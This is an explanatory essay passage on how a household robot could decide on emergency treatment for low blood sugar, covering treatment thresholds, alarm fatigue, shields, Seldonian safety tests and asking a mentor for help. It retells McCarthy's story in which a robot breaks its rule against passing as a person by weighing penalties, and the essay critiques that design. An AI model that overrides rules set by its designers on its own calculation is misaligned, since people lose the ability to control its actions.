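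Suppose a neighbour is in the room with a glucose meter and can get a reading in one minute. The meter detects 98% of low readings and gives a false low for 5% of other people. The delay costs someone with low blood sugar 1 point out of 100. The average gains, compared with doing nothing, are:

- Give glucagon now: 100p − 2(1 − p)
- Test first, and give it only if the reading is low: 0.98 × 99p − 0.05 × 2(1 − p)

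Testing first is better than doing nothing once p exceeds about 0.1%, and better than treating at once until p reaches about 39%.

| Probability of low blood sugar | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Neither test nor treat |
| 0.1% to 39% | Test, then treat if the reading is low |
| Above 39% | Treat at once |

At 40%, the man in the armchair is almost exactly at the upper threshold. Treating at once gains 38.8 points and testing first gains 38.7, so it hardly matters which the robot chooses. If the neighbour needed five minutes to find the meter, and each minute lost another point, the upper threshold would fall to 22% and the robot should clearly treat first. With a perfect meter and a one-minute delay, the threshold would rise to 67%. In the original example, missing 2% of lows loses about twice as many points as the delay does.

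An unconscious visitor with no known diabetes would be a different case. *Pupillary Responses and Vital Signs in Hypoglycemic Patients with Impaired Consciousness* attributes about 5% of comas to all metabolic disorders combined, including low blood sugar, but Sanello and colleagues call low blood sugar one of the most common causes of confusion or unconsciousness that ambulance crews see in adults. Either way, the visitor probably falls in the range where testing comes before treatment. All 33 Californian ambulance agencies whose protocols Sanello and colleagues reviewed require a glucose check for such patients.

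The robot can avoid the choice by giving the man in the armchair the spray first and having the neighbour test his blood sugar with a finger prick straight afterwards. If glucagon raises blood sugar by 3 mg/dL a minute, as in the earlier example, a reading one minute later will be about 3 mg/dL higher than before the spray. The test comes too late to prevent an unnecessary dose, but it can still show whether to look for another cause.

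He may be unwell even if the reading is normal. RACGP points out that some people develop ketoacidosis without very high blood sugar, including people who take SGLT2 inhibitors, a family of diabetes drugs.

If nobody can test the man's blood sugar, his response to treatment gives some evidence of whether it was low. Porcellati and colleagues write that doctors accept prompt recovery after glucose rises as sufficient proof of a severe low. Suppose 80% of people with low blood sugar wake within 15 minutes of the spray, compared with 10% of people unconscious for other reasons. The probability that his blood sugar was low then rises from 40% to 84% if he wakes in that time and falls to 13% if he doesn't.

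Even 13% is well above the 2% threshold, so a second dose could still be worthwhile. It would probably help less than the first, but if B fell to 20, the threshold would rise only to 9%, which is still below 13%. HealthLink BC's *Diabetes* advises a second injection if the person is still unconscious after 15 minutes and help hasn't arrived.

### Calling an ambulance at the same time

An ambulance crew can help with almost any serious cause, so the robot can call before it knows the cause. It calls through its speaker, which leaves its gripper free for the spray.

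The robot could instead wait 15 minutes to see whether the glucagon works. On the figures above, the man has a 38% chance of waking in that time. Suppose a needless ambulance counts as 5 points of harm, and each minute of delay counts as 1 point if he stays unconscious. Calling at once then causes 0.38 × 5, or 1.9 points of harm on average, while waiting causes 0.62 × 15, or 9.3, so the robot should call at once.

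If a woman is awake, shaky and able to drink, the robot should instead give her juice and stay with her before deciding whether to call. If she has a 95% chance of recovering within 15 minutes, the expected penalty is 4.75 points for calling at once and 0.75 for waiting. When nobody can measure the person's glucose, RACGP likewise advises giving sugar first and considering another cause if there is no improvement after 15 minutes. If one side of the woman's face were drooping, though, she would be much less likely to recover on juice alone, and the robot should call while it checks whether she can swallow.

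### How many alarms are real

The man in the armchair was clearly in trouble by the time the robot tried to wake him. But a robot that watches for emergencies all year also has to decide when to check on someone, and most of what it notices will be harmless.

In the French cohort that Canha and colleagues followed, the simpler of the earlier estimates was 0.124 severe episodes per person per year. Suppose the robot's alarm detects 95% of them and also goes off by mistake on 0.1% of days. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

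P(real | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.124/365) / (0.95 × 0.124/365 + 0.001) ≈ 0.24

A real episode happens on only about one day in 2,900, while a false alarm happens on one day in a thousand. Over a year, that means about 0.12 real alarms and 0.37 false ones, so only about one alarm in four is real.

| False alarms | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| On 0.1% of days | 0.4 | 24% |
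| On 1% of days | 3.7 | 3% |
| On 10% of days | 37 | 0.3% |

Halving the false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real from 24% to 39%, while detecting every episode instead of 95% would raise it only to 25%. With the same alarm, the share would be about 54% in the homes of people who had a severe episode the year before, compared with 21% in the other homes.

An alarm that is right one time in four is accurate enough if the robot responds by going to check on the person. Suppose the robot asks a simple question that 80% of people in insulin shock fail to answer sensibly, compared with 5% of people when the alarm is false. A wrong answer or silence raises the probability of insulin shock from 24% to 84%, which is high enough to treat at once. A sensible answer lowers it to 6%, and the robot can then ask the person to check their glucose.

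Calling an ambulance on the alarm alone would be a mistake. Across the imagined fleet's ten thousand homes, it would send about 3,650 needless ambulances a year, as well as 1,180 that people needed. Some of the needless ones would delay help for somebody else.

### Alarm fatigue

People stop responding to alarms that are often wrong. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 studies of this problem among children and adolescents with type 1 diabetes and their families. It defines alarm fatigue as failing to respond properly to alarms, or switching them off, after frequent false or unnecessary ones. In one anonymous survey, about 25% of parents and carers admitted not responding when the glucose alarm went off repeatedly. In another study, half of those who had stopped using their sensors blamed too many alarms.

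It is unclear how common alarm fatigue is. Some of the studies found none, while others found it in 26% to 50% of participants, and most relied on interviews or questionnaires. Older adults living alone may also respond differently from the parents of a young child. But the effect on rescues could be large. If a neighbour ignored one call in four, she would respond to only 71% of emergencies, even with a system that detected 95% of them.

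A false alarm does more harm than wasting a few minutes. If each needless call makes the neighbour one percentage point more likely to ignore the next real one, and her help would be worth 100 points, then each needless call adds an expected loss of one point on top of the wasted time, even if she is polite about it.

Some false alarms have a cause that a robot could check. Giza and colleagues explain that when someone sleeps on a sensor, glucose drops in the fluid around its tip, and the sensor gives a falsely low reading. A robot could see that a woman was lying on the arm with the sensor, but it would still have to wake her or get a finger-prick reading, because people can have a real low in that position.

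Doctors disagree about where to set the alarm. Some advise a very low limit to avoid nuisance alarms, and others a fairly high one to catch more lows early. Another option is to wait for several abnormal readings in a row. Giza and colleagues cite an analysis in which alarms for a tighter glucose range would have gone off 22% to 41% more often, and waiting for three consecutive abnormal readings reduced that increase. But with readings five minutes apart, the third comes ten minutes after the first, and blood sugar falling at 2 mg/dL a minute would drop another 20 mg/dL in that time.

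A robot doesn't get tired of checking, so it could respond to every low reading by going quietly to the bedroom door, and disturb people only if something looked wrong. The owner might still tire of a machine that appears beside the bed several nights a week, and switch it off. *Glucose alarms approach with flash glucose monitoring system* recommends adjusting alarm limits to each person's needs and preferences, and finding out what caused each alarm. A robot's owner should be able to adjust its visits in the same way.

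### What if the numbers are wrong?

All these results depend on invented values for B and C. Nobody has measured how many times worse untreated low blood sugar is than an unnecessary dose of glucagon, and many people would object to putting a life and a bout of nausea on the same scale.

Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors don't widely use the threshold model, because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones they act on. A 2% threshold for glucagon may look implausibly low, since few people would want a robot to spray glucagon into the nose of a man who was 98% likely to be asleep. But the formula applies only when no further check is available. A robot with a glucose meter should test at 2% instead of treating, and if the man may only be asleep, it should first try to wake him.

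An engineer who is uncertain about the values can vary them and check which decisions stay the same. The table shows the results for the man in the armchair, who has a 40% chance of low blood sugar and a 10% chance of very high blood sugar.

| Drug and assumption | B | C | Threshold | Give it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucagon, original values | 100 | 2 | 2% | Yes |
| Glucagon, ambulance very close | 20 | 2 | 9% | Yes |
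| Glucagon, robot can't turn him if he vomits | 100 | 10 | 9% | Yes |
| Glucagon, both changes | 20 | 10 | 33% | Yes |
| Insulin, original values | 5 | 100 | 95% | No |
| Insulin, no ambulance for hours | 50 | 100 | 67% | No |
| Insulin, very small dose | 5 | 20 | 80% | No |
| Insulin, both changes | 50 | 20 | 29% | No |

Giving glucagon and withholding insulin remain the right decisions after every change. At these probabilities, withholding glucagon would be right only if C were more than two-thirds of B. Giving insulin would be right only if its benefit to someone with very high blood sugar were more than nine times its harm to everyone else. A doctor would be very unlikely to accept either assumption.

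A more realistic danger would be confusing glucagon with insulin. Porcellati and colleagues describe a simulated emergency in which some helpers picked up an insulin pen instead of the glucagon and injected insulin. If a robot did this once in 100 rescues, it would raise C, the harm of trying to give glucagon, by about a point, or half its original value. The decision would stay the same, but the engineers would have good reason to make the robot check the label.

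Other decisions are less secure because small changes in the values can reverse them. Whether to test the man first depended on a minute's delay and a few missed readings. For the woman drinking juice, calling an ambulance at once becomes the better choice when her chance of not recovering passes 25%. If a needless ambulance were scored as a loss of 1 point instead of 5, the threshold would be 6%. Doctors and ambulance services should settle such cases in advance.

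The moral objection is strongest when one person is harmed and another benefits, as when a needless ambulance call makes a stranger wait for help. With glucagon, the same man bears both risks, and he can say beforehand how much each matters to him. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm by a weight that reflects the patient's values. If he dreaded vomiting enough to triple C, the threshold would rise from 2% to about 6%.

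A helper who doesn't use numbers still has to weigh benefit against harm. Giving sugar to a stranger who has a 5% chance of low blood sugar means acting as if the benefit, if their blood sugar is low, were at least 19 times the harm if it isn't. Other people can question that ratio more easily if it is written down.

### Deciding without probabilities

The probabilities may be even less certain than the values of B and C, but worst-case rules don't require probabilities. Maximin selects the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Minimax regret selects the action with the smallest maximum regret, which is the shortfall from the best result possible in the same situation. Engineers could use minimax regret to compare policies in simulated homes.

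Suppose the man has either low blood sugar, which will kill him without glucagon, or a brain bleed that nobody can treat in time. Full recovery scores 100, death scores 0, and the side effects of unnecessary glucagon subtract 2 points.

| Action | Low blood sugar | Untreatable bleeding | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give glucagon | 100 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

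Under maximin, the robot would do nothing. It would let a man die of low blood sugar, which is treatable, to avoid making him feel sick if he were dying of something else. Minimax regret chooses glucagon, the sensible option, because its maximum regret is 2 points. It also rules out insulin, which would leave a man with low blood sugar at least as badly off as doing nothing.

But minimax regret ignores how unlikely a possibility is. As long as low blood sugar is on the list of possible causes, a robot following this rule would give glucagon to anyone it found with their eyes shut, even a guest taking a nap. To prevent this, somebody has to decide which possibilities are too unlikely to count, and that requires at least a rough probability. The rule is more useful for someone like the man with type 1 diabetes, who won't wake up and whose blood sugar could well be low. The robot can give him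 glucagon without working out whether the chance of low blood sugar is 20% or 60%.

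## Actions the robot may never take

Suppose a robot finds a woman unresponsive beside a spilled glass of juice. Sugar on her fingertip makes the glucose meter read far too high, and the robot puts the chance of very high blood sugar at 97%. With the illustrative values used earlier, the treatment threshold for insulin is about 95%, so the robot calculates that an injection would gain 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100, or 1.85 points on average. The arithmetic is correct, but the 97% is wrong because it is based on a false reading. If her blood sugar is actually low, the injection could kill her.

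A hard constraint is a limit the robot may not cross, whatever it expects to gain. One such constraint would ban the robot from giving insulin to unresponsive people. The ban loses 5 points when the person's blood sugar is very high and saves 100 when it isn't, so it is worth having unless the robot's diagnoses are right more than about 95% of the time, however confident the robot is in any one of them.

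### Penalties, averages and bans

Engineers can penalize harmful actions in the robot's score, limit the average harm, or limit the harm from each action. Only a limit on each action rules out a single fatal error. In the table, R is the robot's total reward in an episode, C is the harm it causes, and E is the average over all episodes.

| Type of limit | Formula | Can the robot give insulin to an unresponsive person? |
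|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Maximise E[R] − λE[C] | Yes, if it expects to gain enough |
| Limit on average harm | Maximise E[R] while keeping E[C] ≤ d | Yes, if it does so rarely enough |
| Limit on every action | Choose each action from an allowed set | No |

λ sets the size of the penalty, but a low enough estimate of the risk will outweigh any penalty, as the 97% did. Like other trial and error, a penalty also teaches the robot only after the harm. In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) tested a penalty in a simulated road-crossing game. A learner that lost points for hitting cars did no better than one without the penalty.

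A limit on average harm turns the robot's problem into a constrained Markov decision process, which counts harm separately from reward:

maximise E[∑ r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[∑ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

Here r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, c is the harm that action causes, and d is the highest average harm allowed. The sums run over all the steps in an episode. Extra reward can no longer make up for exceeding the limit, but the limit applies only to the average. If d allows one fatal error per 1,000 episodes, the imagined fleet, with 1,240 episodes a year, could make one fatal error every year and stay within the limit.

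In theory, setting d, the limit on average harm, to zero would ban fatal errors, because harm can't be negative, so it averages zero only if none occurs. But engineers have to estimate the average from data. After 1,240 episodes without a fatal error, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.4 per 1,000, at 95% confidence.

A limit can apply to every action rather than to an average. In each state, the robot may choose only from a set of allowed actions, which never includes giving insulin when the person is unresponsive. To follow this rule, the robot has to recognise that the person is unresponsive and that the pen contains insulin, but it doesn't have to estimate how much harm the insulin would do.

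### How a shield works

Engineers can enforce such a limit with a shield, a separate checker that blocks or replaces a proposed action that would break a hard constraint. It works in four steps:

1. The robot's policy proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts what the action would do, or looks up its type.
3. It checks the result against the hard constraints.
4. It lets the action through or replaces it with an allowed one.

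*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a function ∇ that gives the set of allowed actions ∇(s) for each state s. If the policy's choice π(s) is in that set, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot takes the allowed action with the highest estimated value. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), other shields substitute a fixed safe action or the allowed action closest to the policy's choice.

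A short list for insulin shock could contain three rules:

- **Rule 1:** Never give insulin to an unresponsive person.
- **Rule 2:** Never put food or drink in the mouth of someone who cannot swallow.
- **Rule 3:** Never delay the emergency call for an unresponsive person.

Suppose "delay" means failing to call within one minute, as in the earlier protocol. The robot found the woman a minute ago and hasn't called yet. The table shows how the shield would handle four proposals, each with one action for the gripper and one for the speaker.

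| Gripper | Speaker | Rules broken | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inject insulin | Say her name again | 1 and 3 | Gives glucagon and calls |
| Pour juice into her mouth | Call the emergency number | 2 | Gives glucagon and calls |
| Give glucagon | Say her name again | 3 | Gives glucagon and calls |
| Give glucagon | Call the emergency number | None | Gives glucagon and calls |

Rule 3 requires an action instead of forbidding one. Once the minute is up, the only speaker action still allowed is calling. The shield checks the gripper and the speaker separately because replacing the whole proposal with a phone call would leave the gripper idle.

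Yu and colleagues consider opaque learned policies unsuitable for healthcare because people can't easily understand or verify them. With a shield, engineers could still use such a policy to find the drawer and grip the spray, while the rules limit what it can do with an insulin pen.

### Where a shield can fail

The shield depends on what the robot perceives. If the robot wrongly judges that 5% of people who can't swallow are able to, rule 2 will let it pour juice into those people's mouths. A better rule would forbid the robot to put food or drink in anyone's mouth and only let it hand over a glass. People who can't swallow usually can't lift a glass to their lips either, so this rule depends much less on the robot's judgement.

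Other shields have to predict consequences. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action in every state of a simulated grid containing lava. The engineer chooses the acceptable risk, such as 1% or 0.1%, and this determines how far the learner must stay from the lava. But small risks add up over a rescue. If each of the six first-aid steps carried an independent 0.1% risk of a fatal error, the risk per episode would be about 0.6%, which would mean roughly seven fatal errors a year across the fleet.

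The predictions also depend on a model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a method that allows only actions that are provably safe in a written model of the world. The proof holds only for that model, and a patient's body may behave differently. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by requiring an action to be safe in several plausible models at once. They prove that the method stays safe with high probability under certain assumptions, and they tested it in simulation and on real robots.

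Suppose, for example, that a rule forbids the robot to leave someone whose glucose could fall below 54 mg/dL within half an hour. For the untreated woman whose glucose was 70, the earlier model predicted 59 with one plausible value of p₁ and 45 with another. A shield that used only the first value would let the robot leave her, but one that checked both would make it stay.

A shield can also distort what the robot learns. For example, the policy might propose juice and the shield might substitute glucagon. If the woman recovers and the log records the juice as the action taken, the robot would wrongly learn that juice helped her. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises training on the action the robot carried out. The safe-learning survey adds that a shielded learner may become too cautious because it never experiences some situations.

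Researchers disagree about how long to keep a shield. The survey suggests lifting it gradually as the learner's own policy becomes safe. Nikonova and colleagues warn that a trained learner may still act unsafely in an unfamiliar situation, so one version of their method checks every action throughout training. They tested it only on five simple games, including Ms. Pac-Man, but their warning applies strongly to insulin shock, since most robots will encounter their first case long after training ends.

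### The Seldonian method

A shield controls what a robot does during an emergency. Engineers also need to control how its policy changes between emergencies, since an update meant to reduce false alarms might make it slower to help. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, developed a method for this and tested it on insulin dosing. They call it Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines an unwanted outcome, and the algorithm must satisfy:

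Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data collected so far, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the policy it returns. In the insulin test, g measures how much more low blood sugar the new policy causes than the old one, so g ≤ 0 means no increase. The user chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of an increase.

The general version of the algorithm splits the data in two, using one part to pick a promising policy and the other to calculate a cautious upper limit on g. If that limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the new policy; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The test needs separate data because a policy chosen for looking safe on some data will usually look safer on that data than it really is.

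The user doesn't need to know which policies are dangerous, only to recognise the unwanted outcome when it happens. A diabetes specialist could mark each past day as 1 if blood sugar fell too low and 0 if it didn't. The strictest version of the test then adds a safety margin to the observed average:

margin = √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

Here m is the number of days. With δ at 0.05 and 180 days of data, the margin is about nine percentage points. If blood sugar fell too low on 4% of those days, the upper limit would be 13%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 15,000 days of data, or 41 years.

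Thomas and colleagues therefore used a less demanding test for insulin, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve. They call an algorithm that relies on such an assumption "quasi-Seldonian", and its guarantee may not hold if the assumption is wrong.

### What the insulin experiment found

An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), describes the experiment in detail. It used one virtual adult from a diabetes simulator of the kind described earlier. The patient ate three meals a day, with random sizes and times, and injected insulin before each one according to a standard formula:

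insulin = (glucose − target)/CF + carbohydrate/CR

CF and CR are personal settings that a doctor normally estimates and then adjusts every few months. If the patient's glucose is 50 mg/dL above target before a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CF of 12.5 and a CR of 10 give a dose of 10 units. Those settings were nearly ideal for this patient. A CF of 10 and a CR of 8.5 give a dose of about 12 units, and those settings often caused low blood sugar.

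The researchers assumed that a doctor had specified a range for each setting, and the simulation drew new values from those ranges every day. Each algorithm could then choose one of 27 narrower ranges. A standard algorithm chose the one with the best predicted score, while the quasi-Seldonian algorithm first required 95% confidence that low blood sugar would not increase.

The score already penalised low readings twice as heavily as equally distant high ones, but the standard algorithm still often chose settings that caused more low blood sugar. In the 2019 results, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it safely improved on the doctor's ranges with one to five months of data.

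An algorithm with a failure rate of about 1.5% could still have zero failures in 200 trials, and a single virtual adult can't represent all patients. Thomas and colleagues say that neither algorithm was meant for direct clinical use. But the experiment showed that a penalty engineers chose to protect a patient can fail to do so.

The method limits average harm, with a stated level of confidence, so it could still allow an individual action that kills someone. If one person in 100 died under the old policy, a new policy with the same death rate would satisfy the constraint. A household robot would also need a shield to block forbidden actions.

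It would also need far more data than an insulin calculator, which gets a new result every day. Even at the higher estimate of 2,400 severe episodes a year, the fleet would take over six years to collect 15,000. Until then, the answer would often be "No Solution Found", and the robots would keep their original protocol.

### Later versions

Researchers have since extended the method to other kinds of learning. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies it to machines that must work with unfamiliar partners, and cites an earlier version for situations that change over time. That earlier version could matter for a robot whose owner becomes more sensitive to insulin with age. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same kind of test when training language models, and rejects a model unless the test shows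 with high confidence that unsafe behaviour stays below a limit.

A robot company may buy its foundation model from another firm. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policies it produces but can't regulate a policy that someone else trained. The paper's own method can regulate such a policy by rejecting some of the actions it proposes. But this method controls expected risk, so the robot would still need a separate ban on giving insulin to an unresponsive person.

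None of these methods guarantees that the robot will never cause harm. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, an overview of the Seldonian work, explains that an algorithm that needed such a guarantee would be unable to act. An insulin calculator would then keep the doctor's settings, which is less risky than a robot doing nothing beside an unconscious person.

### Emergencies have no safe stop

Most machines have a safe stop, such as a red button that freezes a factory arm so that nobody gets hurt. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe that this works in closed settings such as factories and laboratories. They argue that in a home, engineers also have to plan for what happens after an accident, including how to treat the people involved.

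Engineers who build a shield for a warehouse robot can have it replace any forbidden action with standing still. If a household robot stood still during insulin shock, the patient could die because her brain would stay short of glucose.

Ordinary safety features can also prevent treatment. Kojima and colleagues describe sensors that stop a robot as soon as it touches something. That makes sense when an arm swings into a passer-by, but a robot can't put a spray into someone's nostril without touching her face. A limit on force would protect her from a heavy arm and still allow the treatment.

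A ban on handling medicine would do even more harm. Suppose the woman's glucose is 42 mg/dL, the ambulance is 20 minutes away and her glucagon spray is in the drawer. The robot calls for help, then proposes giving her the spray. The shield blocks this because glucagon is a medicine, so the robot waits. She could die before the ambulance arrives, with no rule violation in the robot's log.

A company might still prefer this ban because it is simple and prevents every injection of insulin. But the ban also blocks glucagon, which gained 38.8 points on average in the earlier example of the man in the armchair, while insulin lost 89.5. If the robot would otherwise always give one of the two drugs, the ban would help only if the robot chose insulin more than 30% of the time. A ban on insulin alone would be better, because it would prevent the deadly injection and allow glucagon.

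The narrower ban does require the robot to tell the drugs apart. The owner could make this easier by keeping the nasal spray in a holder on the robot and the insulin in a cupboard the robot can't open. Even if it misread a label, the robot would then be unable to make the most dangerous mistake, which is giving insulin instead of the spray.

Engineers also have to decide what the robot does when every action breaks a rule. The method by Nikonova and colleagues then picks an action at random. That may be acceptable in a video game, but a robot caring for an unconscious woman could end up injecting her with insulin. A recovery policy would be better, which the textbook describes as a policy trained to take over when the usual one is heading toward danger. For insulin shock, engineers could simply have the robot take the next step in the first-aid protocol.

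### "The Robot and the Baby"

*The Robot and the Baby* (McCarthy, 2004), a short story by a founder of artificial intelligence research, shows how badly chosen limits could affect a rescue. A household robot called R781 works for a mother addicted to alcohol and crack. Her 23-month-old son, Travis, is starving because nobody shows him affection. The law discourages robots from passing as people, so the designers have made them look like metal spiders and speak in an unpleasant voice. When R781 tells the mother that Travis may die, she orders it to love him itself.

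The robot's program gives each outcome a value:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Travis dies | −0.883 |
| Travis believes the robot is a person | −0.900 |
| The robot informs the authorities about its owner | −1.02 |
| The robot pretends to love Travis, as ordered | +0.902 |

The robot calculates a value of 0.902 for pretending to love Travis and 0.900 for obeying the rule against passing as a person. It therefore wraps itself in a blanket, makes a doll-like face and imitates a woman's voice, and Travis drinks his bottle. A committee later finds that raising the penalty for imitating a human by 0.05 would have prevented the rescue, and its members can't agree on whether to recommend the change.

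The story is fiction, but the design mistake is realistic. The rule against passing as a person was only a penalty, so a slightly higher value could override it. That saved Travis, who would have died under a hard constraint. But the penalty was also a poor safeguard, because without the mother's angry order, the robot would have left him to die. The program rated his death as less bad than his mistaking a robot for a person.

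The simplest way to save the child was to call for help, but the program rated calling as worse than the child's death. Privacy campaigners had lobbied for that rating, and apparently nobody had compared it with the others. Real engineers could make the same mistake if one team set the penalty for sharing private information and another set the value of a rescue.

The robot would also have stopped caring for Travis too soon. Its manufacturer explains that once it calculated that he would barely survive without it, the rule about imitation would take priority and it would drop him. The committee has to order it to continue. A household robot would make the same mistake if it left someone after one good glucose reading.

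Before selling a robot, engineers can vary the weights, as in the armchair example, to look for such narrow margins. If changing a weight by a few per cent determines whether the robot rescues someone, they should replace that calculation with an explicit rule.

### Ranking the rules

One solution is to rank the rules instead of adding up their values. The robot compares its options by the most important rule and uses the next one only to break a tie. If life had ranked above privacy, R781 would have called for help regardless of the coefficients.

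Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics are ranked, and the highest forbids a robot to harm a person or to let one come to harm by doing nothing, so it would not allow a robot to stand still beside someone in a coma. But the law describes outcomes, and Thomas and colleagues point out that a programmer can't tell by looking inside a neural network whether it will produce them. A robot can check whether it is obeying "never give insulin to an unresponsive person" much more easily than "never let anyone come to harm".

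Some rules belong above the ranking because the robot should never trade them off against anything. A rule works as a hard constraint if breaking it is almost never right and the robot can still do something useful while obeying it.

| Possible rule | When breaking it would help | What the robot could still do | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never give insulin to an unresponsive person | Very rarely | Call and give glucagon | Hard constraint |
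| Never put food or drink in anyone's mouth | Rarely | Hand over a glass or give glucagon | Hard constraint |
| Never delay the emergency call | Rarely | Treat the person during the call | Hard constraint with a time limit |
| Never handle medicine | Whenever someone needs glucagon | Only call and wait | Reject |
| Never share private information | Whenever the ambulance service needs it | Call without giving the person's history | Rank below saving a life |

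The main objection to a strict ranking is that it ignores the size of the risk. If reducing the risk of death always came first, the robot would wake its owner every 15 minutes all night, because each check would make her slightly safer. Engineers could apply the top rule only when the chance of insulin shock exceeds, say, 1%. That brings back a number, and the robot would behave very differently at 0.9% and 1.1%. But a doctor can judge whether a 1% risk justifies waking someone, which is much easier than judging a coefficient of 0.900.

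An exception to a ban can do more harm than good if the robot misapplies it. Insulin might help an unresponsive person whose blood sugar is very high when no ambulance can arrive for hours. Suppose this is true of one unresponsive person in 1,000, and giving that person insulin gains 50 points. If the robot also mistakenly gives insulin to five of the others and loses 100 points each time, the exception gains 50 points and loses 500. The exception would be worth adding only if mistakes were less than half as common as real cases. It would be safer to let a doctor on the phone decide in such a rare situation.

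No list of forbidden actions can cover every possible harm. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent harmful behaviour that the user never considered, and the same is true of a shield. A robot could give glucagon, call an ambulance and obey all three rules while the woman lay with her face in a cushion. An engineer could add a rule about keeping her airway clear, but a robot too weak to turn her over would still need somebody to help.

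## Asking for help in time

A robot that doesn't know whether a drowsy man can swallow could find out by giving him juice or by asking a mentor who knows, such as a relative, a doctor or another program. Asking can teach it the right action without putting him at risk. If the man is in insulin shock, the robot has to recognise that it needs an answer, and the answer has to arrive before he gets much worse.

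### The mentor model

Plaut and colleagues describe a learner that faces T situations, one after another. In round t, it sees the situation x_t and either chooses an action y_t itself or asks the mentor. If it asks, it learns the mentor's action and takes it. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, assuming that none has happened yet. Since multiplying the payoffs gives the overall chance, the learner's shortfall against the mentor is:

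R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t)

Here m(x_t) is the mentor's action, and both products run over all the rounds. Suppose a mentor would have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in one emergency and a 98% chance in the next, or 97.0% overall. A robot that matches the mentor in the first but has only a 90% chance in the second has an 89.1% chance overall, a shortfall of about 0.079.

Plaut and colleagues want the expected shortfall to approach zero as T grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero, because a robot that asked every time would never become self-sufficient.

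To ask less often, the robot has to reuse old answers. The model therefore assumes what they call local generalization:

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The left side is the change in safety when the robot is in situation x but copies the mentor's answer for a different situation, x′. The right side is a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.01 and the situations are 0.5 apart, copying the answer adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

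### Why asking rarely can fail

Local generalization alone does not make rare questions safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that asks in a vanishing share of rounds, the worst-case expected shortfall approaches 1:

lim sup E[R_T] = 1 as T → ∞

The "sup" refers to the worst combination of mentor and payoffs that the assumptions allow. A shortfall of 1 means the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is certain to cause one.

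Suppose a robot makes a million decisions and asks for help with 1,000 of them. A number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and that range divides into 10,000 bands. In each band, one of two treatments is safe, but knowing which one is safe in one band doesn't help the robot choose in any other. The robot can ask about at most 1,000 bands, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 others and gets about half of them wrong.

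With L equal to 1, a wrong guess causes catastrophe only about once in 40,000 times, because local generalization limits how dangerous the guess can be. But the robot guesses wrong about 450,000 times, so it has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas the mentor would never have caused one.

Medicine is more orderly than that. If glucagon is right for an unconscious person at 40 mg/dL and at 44, it is almost certainly right at 42. The theorem shows that a robot's designers must rely on some order like this, and state it, before they let the robot ask for help less often.

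### When a few questions are enough

The second result assumes that the mentor's answers follow a pattern simple enough to learn. The designers give the learner a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's. The VC dimension, one measure of how complicated such a set is, is the largest number of situations for which its policies can give every possible combination of answers.

Suppose each rule has the form "give sugar if glucose is below c", with a different c for each rule. At a reading of 55, the robot would give sugar under some rules and not under others. But it would never give sugar at 65 and withhold it at 55 under the same rule, so the VC dimension of these rules is only 1. The VC dimension was 10,000 in the example with 10,000 unrelated bands, which is why the robot could not learn the pattern from 1,000 questions.

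Plaut and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is finite and the situations vary with enough randomness, some algorithm achieves both goals:

E[R_T] → 0 and E[Q_T]/T → 0

Q_T is the number of questions. Without the randomness, an adversary could keep picking readings right next to the cut-off, where the robot is least sure. The proof also covers such adversaries, but only for sets of policies with a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter test of simplicity.

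The guarantee compares the robot only with its mentor. If the mentor often makes fatal mistakes, a robot with no shortfall will make them too. Plaut and colleagues write that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. That advice is easier to follow for a surgical robot, since a surgeon can operate instead. A woman who lives alone may have nobody else to help her, so a robot with a fallible mentor could still improve her chances.

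### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a check for unfamiliar cases:

1. The learner proposes an action, based on the candidate policies that have agreed best with the mentor so far.
2. The algorithm finds the most similar past question to which the mentor answered with that same action.
3. If that case is close enough, the robot acts.
4. Otherwise it asks, follows the answer and stores it.

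It also asks for help at random now and then, to keep correcting the learner. The example below describes each case with two numbers, the person's glucose divided by 10 and an alertness score from 0 to 10. The robot may act if the distance is 1 or less.

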